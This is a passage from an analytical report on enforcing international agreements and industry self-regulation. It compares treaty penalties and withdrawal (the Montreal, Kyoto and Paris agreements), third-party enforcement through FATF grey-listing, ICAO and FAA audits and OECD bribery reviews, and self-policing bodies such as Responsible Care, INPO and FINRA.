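Two other findings fit Chayes and Chayes better. Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms, Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, a short interview. Studies that measured a treaty's effects from its signing also found the largest effects, while those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones and those that measured from entry into force found none, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do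 not work, study concludes*. He and his colleagues infer that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the legal duty that follows. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change.

Selection bias limits all these findings, and combining 82 studies does not remove it because many of them share it. States that would have behaved well anyway are more likely to join, which makes treaties look more effective than they are. Governments also write treaties about problems that are getting worse, which can make the treaties look less effective than they are. States accept penalties more readily when they do not expect to face them, so treaties with penalties could have better results even if the penalties did nothing.

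Before it had results, the team planned to compare types of enforcement, which makes a chance finding less likely. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside fines and legal penalties. The final result may therefore depend on where researchers draw the line between enforcement and transparency.

Investment treaties suggest that enforcement alone may not make a treaty effective. Many of them let a foreign company take a government to arbitration and win damages. Yet when the economists Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki combined 2,107 estimates from 74 studies, they found that the treaties' effect on foreign investment was so small it could be considered zero. They allow that current methods may be too imprecise to detect a real effect. The synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues does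 not cover most investment treaties, because they have only two members.

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" without enforcement, which goes further than their evidence. An average across treaties cannot show whether a particular treaty worked, and failing to detect an effect does not show that there was none.

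### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol combines nearly everything either side recommends. A committee of ten member countries examines breaches, and a country can report itself. The usual response is a plan with deadlines. The full membership can also caution a country or suspend its rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals. Richer members pay into a fund that has spent about $4 billion since 1991 helping developing countries replace these chemicals. Members may not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers.

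In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. As with the tankers, the response combined pressure with help. The members restricted Russia's exports, donors paid towards closing its factories, and production ended in 2000.

Downs and colleagues doubted that the Montreal Protocol was deep. They cite Barrett's 1994 view that it may have brought the world little more benefit than countries would have achieved separately, and other work suggesting that it only wrote down cuts polluters already intended to make. Their doubt was reasonable for the 1987 text, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFC consumption by 2000. But in 1990 the members agreed to a complete phase-out, and developing countries, where use had been growing, had to finish theirs by 2010. Barrett later credited much of the treaty's success to its trade restrictions.

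In 2018, atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of CFC-11, once widely used in insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter after 2012, although no country was supposed to be producing it. Other scientists traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

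The members did not suspend any of China's rights, so the episode supports the case for dialogue between states. But the firms were breaking Chinese law for profit, and inspections and punishment within China helped stop them. Chayes and Chayes had noted that many treaties bind governments in order to change what private companies do, which requires a state to have its own enforcement system.

The discovery also depended on monitoring that few treaties have. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, and scientists can measure it without relying on government reports.

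### Two climate treaties

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had unusually strict penalties for an environmental treaty. It limited the emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had the excess, plus 30 per cent, deducted from its limit for the next period, and lost the right to sell emission allowances. The treaty's enforcement branch also suspended several countries, including Greece and Bulgaria, from emissions trading until they corrected problems with their emissions records.

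Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave, and put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion. The treaty let any member leave on a year's notice. Canada's membership ended on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the commitment period, so nobody ruled on whether it had met its target.

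The penalty had been weak even before that. It reduced a country's allowance for the next period, but a country had a limit in that period only if it agreed to one, and Canada, Japan and Russia had all refused.

The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, at least on paper, though nine did so only by buying allowances or credits. Many of the targets were easy to meet. Emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed along with heavy industry after 1990, the baseline year for most countries, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions elsewhere. The United States, whose target would have required large cuts, never ratified the treaty.

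The 2015 Paris Agreement has no penalties. Each country writes its own target, must submit a new one every five years and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to reach the target. If a country fails to submit a target or report, a committee of twelve experts looks into the case. The agreement requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can talk to the government, recommend a plan, help the country seek money and publish a finding of the failure.

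The Paris Agreement is close to what Chayes and Chayes recommended, and it attracted almost every country, including the large developing countries whose emissions the Kyoto Protocol had not limited. Only 13 of its 195 members met the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets, though more than 100 had submitted them by the end of the year. It is harder to say whether the agreement has reduced emissions. Projections of future warming have fallen since 2015, but solar power has also become cheaper, which would have cut emissions even without the agreement.

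### The right to leave

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, so a country may leave even a treaty without penalties. Canada's government had also opposed the Kyoto target for years before any penalty was due. Penalties are therefore only one reason countries leave, but the right to leave limits how large a penalty can be.

Suppose that the others detect a breach and impose a fine, *F*. Unlike in the earlier model, they go on cooperating with the breaker if it pays. It can also leave without paying. As before, *R* is what it receives in each period as a member, and *d* is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. Let *W* be what it would receive in each period outside. From the next period on, staying is worth *dR*/(1 − *d*) and leaving is worth *dW*/(1 − *d*). The member pays only if:

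***F* ≤ *d*(*R* − *W*)/(1 − *d*)**

A body can collect no more from a member than staying in is worth to that member. With *R* = 3, *W* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, the limit is 2. If outsiders still enjoy most of the benefits, so that *W* is 2.5, the limit falls to 0.5. A treaty fine of 10 would only make the member more likely to leave. Expulsion is no stronger, because it leaves the member no worse off than if it had left by choice.

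The three environmental treaties differ greatly in what a country loses by leaving:

| Treaty | Possible response to a breach | Main loss on leaving | Members that have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Plan with deadlines, financial help, suspension of rights | Trade in controlled chemicals; access to the fund | None |
| Kyoto Protocol | Smaller future allowance; suspension from emissions trading | Access to the emissions market | Canada |
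| Paris Agreement | Dialogue, advice, published findings | Reputation and a say in the rules | United States, twice |

Withdrawals from treaties have also undone some of the successes that Chayes and Chayes described. The United States left the ABM treaty in 2002, after giving six months' notice. North Korea, which had accepted nuclear inspections under pressure in 1992, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a weapon in 2006. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. More recently, the Baltic states, Finland and Poland have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines because they fear a Russian attack.

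Chayes and Chayes discuss withdrawal clauses mainly in footnotes, where they note that using one does not break the law, although it may weaken the treaty. Compliance rates can therefore hide a treaty's failures, because a state that leaves no longer counts as a violator.

Downs and colleagues blur the same distinction when they list the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced, among the violations of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. Japan began building the ship in 1937, after its participation in the treaty ended in 1936. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, which was 20 per cent over its announced size, is a better example of cheating.

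Treaty designers can make leaving less attractive by requiring notice, which gives the other members time to respond. If the notice period is long enough, they can judge a breach before the offender leaves. The Kyoto Protocol's one-year notice was too short for this, because members' emissions were compared with their targets only after a five-year period.

Members could also pay a deposit when they join, and lose it if they leave without paying a fine. A deposit of 3 would raise the limit in the second example from 0.5 to 3.5. Some economists propose refunding clubs for climate policy, which rely on a similar idea.

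But a large deposit may discourage states from joining. Downs and colleagues suggest that deep treaties may need to exclude states that would often break them, and so have fewer members, though they say they don't know whether states have to choose between depth and breadth. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties negotiated by smaller groups tended to have larger effects. This is consistent with such a trade-off, but small groups may also form among states that already agree.

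## Can outsiders do the punishing for a body that cannot?

A member's right to leave limits how heavily a treaty can punish it. Outsiders do not face this limit. A country with weak controls on money laundering can quit the body that criticises them, but foreign banks may still delay its payments. Third-party enforcement is punishment by outsiders, such as banks, insurers, customers or other governments, who act on a body's findings. It has four steps:

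1. The body writes a standard.
2. It assesses each member against the standard.
3. It publishes the results so that outsiders can compare members.
4. Outsiders change how they deal with members that did badly.

The body controls only the first three steps. The outsiders act for their own reasons and may punish too little or too much. Insurers play this role in the nuclear industry and foreign regulators in aviation, but researchers have studied banks most closely.

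### How a country gets on the grey list

Money laundering means disguising criminal income as legitimate. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against it, and FATF later took on terrorist financing too. It has about 40 members, and most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its 40 recommendations. The recommendations are not legally binding, and FATF cannot fine anyone.

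FATF's main tool is the mutual evaluation, a form of peer review. A team of experts reads a country's laws, visits the country and drafts a report. The government can contest the draft, and then FATF's members discuss it and publish a final version. The team rates the country on each recommendation, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and on 11 measures of how well its system works in practice.

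In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, a country became eligible for listing if it met any of these conditions:

- It failed 20 or more of the 40 recommendations.
- It failed three or more of six core recommendations, such as the one requiring banks to identify their customers.
- Its effectiveness was low on six or more of the 11 measures.
- Its effectiveness was low or moderate on nine or more measures, and low on at least two of them.

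A country that refused to take part, or to let FATF publish its results, was also eligible, so it could not escape by staying away. Eligible countries normally had a year to improve before the members decided. Those that still fell short but agreed to a plan went on the grey list. FATF (2026) describes them as countries that have committed to fix their deficiencies within agreed deadlines. Countries that do not cooperate, such as Iran and North Korea, go on a blacklist, and FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against them.

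Grey-listing by FATF imposes no restrictions on a country. The political scientist Julia Morse, who wrote *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021), explained in a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center why banks respond to it anyway. Regulators require banks to examine riskier customers more closely, and fine banks that don't. Such fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. The rules leave banks to work out which customers are risky, and a customer's country is an easy guide. FATF's list is simple to add to a bank's risk model.

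A bank may then delay payments from a listed country, charge more for them, or close the accounts that the country's banks hold with it. Firms and families who depend on foreign payments lose money, and the country's banks ask their government for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad were important advocates of reform. La Trobe University's *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) also describes businesses and civil society groups using the threat of economic harm to press governments to comply.

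### What a listing costs

The cost of listing is hard to estimate because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which put off investors anyway. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) compared 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had listed at some point between 2000 and 2017. They started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from factors such as interest rates, commodity prices and credit ratings, and used an algorithm to pick out those that predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while controlling for both sets.

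Listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5. A loss of that size in one quarter is about 1.9 per cent of a year's output. The estimate depends on how long a period counts as the time of listing. It was 7.6 per cent when the period covered three quarters on either side of the announcement, and 4.8 per cent when it covered one. Listings made up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations, so the estimate rests on few events.

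Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of publication from what investors had already learned during the evaluation. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. When a country came off the list, it recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A country therefore gains less by getting off the list than it would have by staying off it.

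Other researchers find no statistically significant economic harm from listing. Morse had estimated that listing cut lending by foreign banks by about 15 per cent, but missing data left her with only ten listed countries. A later reanalysis, using 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF had never listed, found a drop of only 2 to 3 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Foreign direct investment and World Bank aid did not fall systematically either. This may be because banks consult many other lists and buy reports on individual clients from specialist companies, so FATF's list adds little to what they know.

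This dispute matters less for compliance than it might seem, because in the repeated game described earlier a member decides by the penalty it expects, and governments clearly expect a large one. An official compared the prospect of a listing to a gun to the head. But a threat that depends on belief is fragile, because governments could see that little happens to other listed countries.

### Laws and practice

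The attacks of September 11 produced many laws against terrorist financing, but these had large gaps. According to Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the number of countries with strong laws rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 in 2015. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) adopted its current listing process in 2010, and Morse attributes a significant part of the increase to the list and to banks' response to it.

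The timing supports her, although FATF also used other kinds of pressure. When Turkey was slow to change its laws, listing was not enough, and FATF had to threaten to suspend the country's membership.

A more serious objection is that passing a law is easier than enforcing it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (2024) reports that 96 per cent of states have made money laundering a crime, yet banks often fail to screen their customers. In field experiments, researchers posed as customers with suspicious profiles, and many banks offered to serve them. Banks in the rich countries that support FATF most strongly were among the worst at screening. In 2022 FATF itself reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still had trouble applying them.

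Countries have good reason to start with laws. Assessors can read a new law in an afternoon but need far longer to judge whether the police use it. If a law is enough to get a country off the list, its banks regain some of their foreign business whether or not the country catches more launderers. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that still cost them money. They stress that their own results concern financial flows and do not show whether listing reduces laundering.

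A government can also use the standard for other purposes. In 2020 Turkey passed a law that it presented as an answer to FATF's criticisms. The law let the interior ministry suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges, which human rights groups saw as a way to control critics. FATF put Turkey back on the grey list the next year. The round of evaluations that began in late 2025 gives more weight to how well a country's system works, which should make it harder to satisfy FATF with laws alone.

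### Airlines and their regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes safety standards for 193 states but cannot ground an aircraft. Since 1999 it has audited how well governments supervise their airlines, airports and air traffic controllers. By mid-2008 all its members had agreed to let it publish their results, as AeroSafety World (2008) reported, although some allowed only a one-page chart. Anyone can now use ICAO's online tool, *Safety Audit Results*, to compare a country's scores with other countries' scores and the world average. ICAO also publishes a red flag if a government does not quickly deal with a significant safety concern.

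Audits of airport and airline security are confidential because, according to ICAO, a published weakness could help an attacker. Bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities may face the same problem.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplies a penalty that ICAO lacks. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the FAA began assessing whether other countries' regulators met ICAO standards. It makes its own assessments rather than simply adopting ICAO's scores. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the standards apply to foreign airlines that fly to the United States or sell seats jointly with American ones. Countries that meet them are in Category 1 and the rest are in Category 2. Airlines from Category 2 countries can usually keep their existing US flights but cannot add new ones. The Flight Safety Foundation described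 a downgrade that had this effect on Costa Rica's airlines. The FAA's April 2025 list of Category 2 countries included Bangladesh and six small states in the eastern Caribbean.

The FAA rates a country's aviation regulator, not its airlines, so a careful airline suffers for its government's neglect. This is unfair, but it gives the airline a reason to lobby for better supervision, as banks do in grey-listed countries.

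In early 2015, ICAO auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO published a red flag in June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand in December. Thailand, which depends heavily on tourists, created a new aviation regulator and made its international airlines reapply for their certificates. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

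The Thai case is good evidence that outsiders can make a government reorganise its regulator. It is harder to judge whether audits and downgrades make flying safer, because accidents have become rarer almost everywhere as aircraft and training have improved.

### Companies that bribe abroad

The 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, requires its members to prosecute companies that bribe foreign officials. The convention has 46 member states, according to *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026). A working group of all the members reviews each country in turn and publishes a report that the country cannot veto.

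Markets do not react to these reports the way banks react to the grey list, but the group once tried to provoke such a reaction. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems. In 2008 the group criticised Britain's outdated bribery laws and warned that business partners and development banks might start checking British companies more closely. Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2010, though the scandal at home also helped.

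Most of the punishment comes from prosecutors. A poor review may embarrass a government into prosecuting its own companies, and American prosecutors can pursue foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. In 2010 the group began a third phase of reviews, which looked closely at whether governments enforced their laws. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2018) tested whether companies responded.

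Companies rarely admit to bribery, so Jensen and Malesky used a survey of foreign firms in Vietnam that hid which ones had paid bribes. Some firms saw a list of ordinary activities, and others saw the same list with a bribe added. Each firm said only how many of the activities it had carried out. If the average were 1.5 for the shorter list and 1.7 for the longer one, about 20 per cent of firms would have paid a bribe.

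After 2010, firms from member states reduced their bribery relative to competitors from other countries. This seems to be partly because those competitors bribed more. According to Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, bribery rose enough among firms from non-member countries to offset the fall among members' firms. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) call this "regulatory leakage". China and India, whose companies compete for many of the same contracts, have not joined the convention.

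Leakage can also happen among members. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, point out that uneven compliance can shift misconduct to the least constrained firms. FATF has less of this problem because it evaluates nearly every country, including non-members.

The evidence comes from one country, and the reviews were not the only change around 2010. The United States was fining companies heavily for foreign bribery, and Britain had just passed its new law. Firms may have been responding to prosecutors who would have acted without any review. Prosecutors can also stop opening cases, as American prosecutors did in February 2025 when President Trump paused new foreign bribery investigations. Those investigations resumed that June under narrower guidelines.

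### When outsiders will act

The three bodies differ in what they give outsiders and in what outsiders can take away:

| Body | Published finding | Who acts on it | What a member can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | A short list of countries | Banks, afraid of fines | Cheap access to foreign payments and capital |
| ICAO | Scores and red flags for each country | Foreign aviation regulators | New air routes |
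| OECD working group | A long report on each country | Mainly prosecutors | Companies' money and contracts |

Outsiders need findings that are public and easy to compare. A bank with customers in 150 countries can check a list but will not read 150 reports. But a simple list loses detail, and puts a country with a few gaps in its laws beside one where terrorists raise money freely.

Outsiders must also want to act and be able to do so without giving up much. Banks act because their own regulators might fine them, so much of what looks like market pressure depends on a few governments with large financial centres. When the FAA acts, it protects American passengers and gives up only some new flights. Few companies have as strong a reason to avoid a supplier whose government scored badly on bribery.

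Finally, the member must depend on the outsider. Most countries need payments in dollars and flights to large markets. Iran and North Korea have stayed on the blacklist for years, partly because sanctions had already cut them off from most of what a listing could take away.

When all these conditions hold, leaving the body doesn't help a country avoid punishment. Suppose banks take 2 from a country in every period when its controls are weak, whether or not it belongs to FATF, and better controls would cost it 1 per period. Reform is then worthwhile even if membership is worth nothing.

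### Who gets hurt, and who gets listed

The size of the punishment depends on how much the outsider earns from the country, not on how badly the country has behaved. Suppose a bank earns $200,000 a year from handling payments for a small island state and $5 million from a large economy. If listing either country adds $300,000 a year to the cost of checking its customers, the bank will drop the island and keep the large economy, even if their failings are identical. These figures are invented, but Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* finds that blacklisting lowered GDP per head in some countries.

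Punishment by outsiders often hurts people who broke no rules, such as families who receive money from relatives abroad and traders whose banks can no longer arrange credit. After FATF listed Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026, American regulators told firms to reassess their country risks but to avoid "wholesale or indiscriminate de-risking", according to Global Relay's *FinCEN tells firms to revisit jurisdictional risk*. Banks may still turn customers away, since regulators fine them for accepting a launderer and seldom for refusing an honest customer. Outsiders who punish every published failure also teach members to hide their failures, which is a problem for any body that wants honest reports.

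Political influence can distort the list too. The ratings make a country eligible, but FATF's members decide by consensus whether to list it. Afronomicslaw (2024) complains that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan, which it counts among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy, have never been listed for it. India's foreign minister claimed in 2021 that his government had helped keep Pakistan on the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine, but has not listed it despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Wealth and membership do not guarantee protection, however, since FATF has listed the United Arab Emirates and its own members Turkey and South Africa.

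In 2024 FATF changed its criteria in response to complaints about its treatment of poor countries. ThePrint reported that it now gives priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries, and countries with large financial sectors. The poorest countries normally come under review only if they pose a significant risk, and they have two years instead of one to improve first. This should reduce the number of poor countries on the list, but banks will still decide how harshly to treat those that remain.

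## Can an industry police its own members?

Banks that act on FATF's grey list decide for themselves how severely to penalise each country. An industry that wants to set the penalties itself can create a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces the industry's rules, sometimes under government supervision. Its staff know the business, and its members have a reason to stop one company's scandal from damaging the rest. But the members are often competitors, so they may go easy on one another or use the rules to hurt a rival.

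Three American industries have tried to police their own members, with very different powers. Responsible Care is a code of conduct for chemical companies. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear power stations on behalf of the companies that run them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices the brokers who buy and sell shares for the public.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
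|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Yes | In theory, but its insurance would suffer | Not if it deals with the public |
| How does the body check members? | Self-assessment, then outside certification from 2005 | Teams of inspectors | Examinations and market surveillance |
| What can a member lose? | Its membership | Standing with other chief executives; cheaper insurance | Money, or the right to trade |
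| Which regulator supervises or backs the body? | None | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Securities and Exchange Commission |

### A code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's own polls found that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except near the plants. The companies' trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care at the end of the decade and required all its members to follow it.

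Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, but could choose how and by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the industry association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody by the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the results.

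King and Lenox tested two theories. In the first, members improve without penalties because they learn from one another, adopt new values and shame poor performers. In the second, poor performers join to hide behind the group's reputation, then make less effort because outsiders have stopped pressuring them.

They used reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency on their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox compared them with the rest in four steps:

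1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that requires emergency action. A pound of arsenic, with a threshold of one pound, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.
3. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight.
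4. They compared how much members' and non-members' scores changed from one year to the next.

Firms were more likely to be members if they were large, polluted more than similar firms, or had names that business students recognised. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. This second test was weak because it could detect an effect only in the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that members did not improve faster.

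The industry as a whole did much better, nearly halving its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period. After 1990, improvement sped up among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Later estimates for 1988 to 2001, which accounted for firms choosing whether to join, still put members' pollution about 16 per cent above that of comparable plants.

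The code may have had a different effect on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Because firms chose whether to join, they used the regulatory pressure each firm faced over pollution, which affected whether it joined but, they argue, not how often its plants had accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they compared members with similar non-members instead, the estimate was 0.66 accidents, less than a quarter as large. Both estimates suggest that the code reduced accidents, but they differ so much that its benefit is very uncertain.

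If the finding is right, companies' own interests may explain it. An explosion destroys a company's equipment and may kill its staff, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even without the threat of penalties. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, so members have more to gain by ignoring that part of the code.

### What outside auditors added

According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), American laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the code's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. The code's wording had not changed, but members were now promising mostly what the law already required. In 2002 the association announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. The scheme started in 2005, and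 members had until the end of 2007 to pass their first audits. Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

The published version of the study (2019) follows 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants, and finds no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) makes the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and finds no significant effect on their likelihood or severity. These results give no reason to assume that certification helps, though they don't rule out a small benefit.

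The audits may have checked the wrong thing, and better detection helps only if it covers the behaviour the body wants to change. A certificate confirms that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but it does not limit what the company's plants emit. A plant with good procedures and heavy emissions can therefore pass.

Andrew King has since written, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful schemes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, evaluate members impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum for changing the rules. According to a federal report he mentions, his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The two studies of certification do not support that claim for emissions or accidents.

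### Nuclear operators and their neighbours' mistakes

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year the companies that ran American nuclear power stations had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, visit each station about every two years and grade it from 1 (the best) to 5.

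INPO does not publish the grades, but it shares them with the chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the institute, describes an annual meeting at which they saw how every company had scored. An executive with a poor grade had to face peers who understood what it meant. INPO cannot fine its members, but a poor grade could also cost a company money, because the operators' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

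Rees argues that nuclear operators cared about one another's failures because, after Three Mile Island, another serious accident at any station could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Events abroad have since supported this explanation. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

Operators have a reason to police each other when an accident at one station harms the rest. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 50 operators and an accident at one station would cost each of the others $500 million in shutdowns and new rules. If one careless operator adds 0.1 per cent a year to the risk of an accident, the other 49 lose an average of $0.5 million a year each, or $24.5 million in total. The group would gain a lot by stopping the carelessness, even if being careless saves that operator $5 million a year.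 But no single operator would spend more than $0.5 million a year to stop it, so they need a body that shares the cost.

The public lumped chemical companies together too, so a shared reputation cannot be the whole explanation. King and Lenox point to other differences. The nuclear industry had far fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a station, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

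Pressure from other operators was not enough at the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania. For years INPO had pressed the station's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to improve, without much success. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the station to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The company proposed a recovery plan, and in early 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's leaders that senior management was at fault. The company's chairman and president both left within months. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, and the first reactor did not restart until 1989.

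INPO's criticism had a large effect once the station was closed and losing money, but INPO had made little progress while the station was running. The NRC might have forced changes at the top by itself, but it seems more likely that the two worked together, with the regulator making delay expensive and the industry's own experts making it hard for the directors to blame a few sleepy operators.

Nuclear safety improved greatly in the decades after 1979. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, stations went from producing less than 60 per cent of their maximum output to about 90 per cent. INPO deserves some of the credit, but several other things changed:

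- The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and kept its own inspectors permanently at the stations.
- Owners closed several troubled reactors in the 1990s, which raised the average of those that remained.
- From the late 1990s many states let electricity companies compete, and specialist companies bought up stations. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked these changes to a rise of about 10 per cent in output.
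- Reactors in other countries also had fewer unplanned shutdowns.

Every operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't use King and Lenox's method of comparing members with non-members. Full membership makes any coordinating body's effect harder to measure.

The system also missed some dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage in years of inspections. The plant's owner was FirstEnergy, whose overgrown trees helped cause the 2003 blackout.

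### Brokers who cannot leave

FINRA has much more authority over its members. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA, with more than 3,000 member firms, is the only general one. It writes rules for its members, examines their records and watches the markets for signs of manipulation. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and it can bar individual brokers. In 2021 it fined the online broker Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to repay customers about $12.6 million.

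FINRA enforces its fines mainly by threatening to exclude firms that don't pay, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that it could not sue to collect them. The threat is strong because a broker has almost no alternative to FINRA membership, so an excluded firm would lose its business. In the earlier model of leaving, the largest fine a member would pay rather than leave was 0.5 when outsiders kept most of the benefits and 3 when they got none.

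The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can amend the rules itself. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, tested how far FINRA, a private body, can go before the government reviews its decisions. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and ordered its expulsion. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of continuing to break the rules and opened a faster case that could have expelled it before the SEC reviewed the decision. Alpine sued, claiming among other things that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional.

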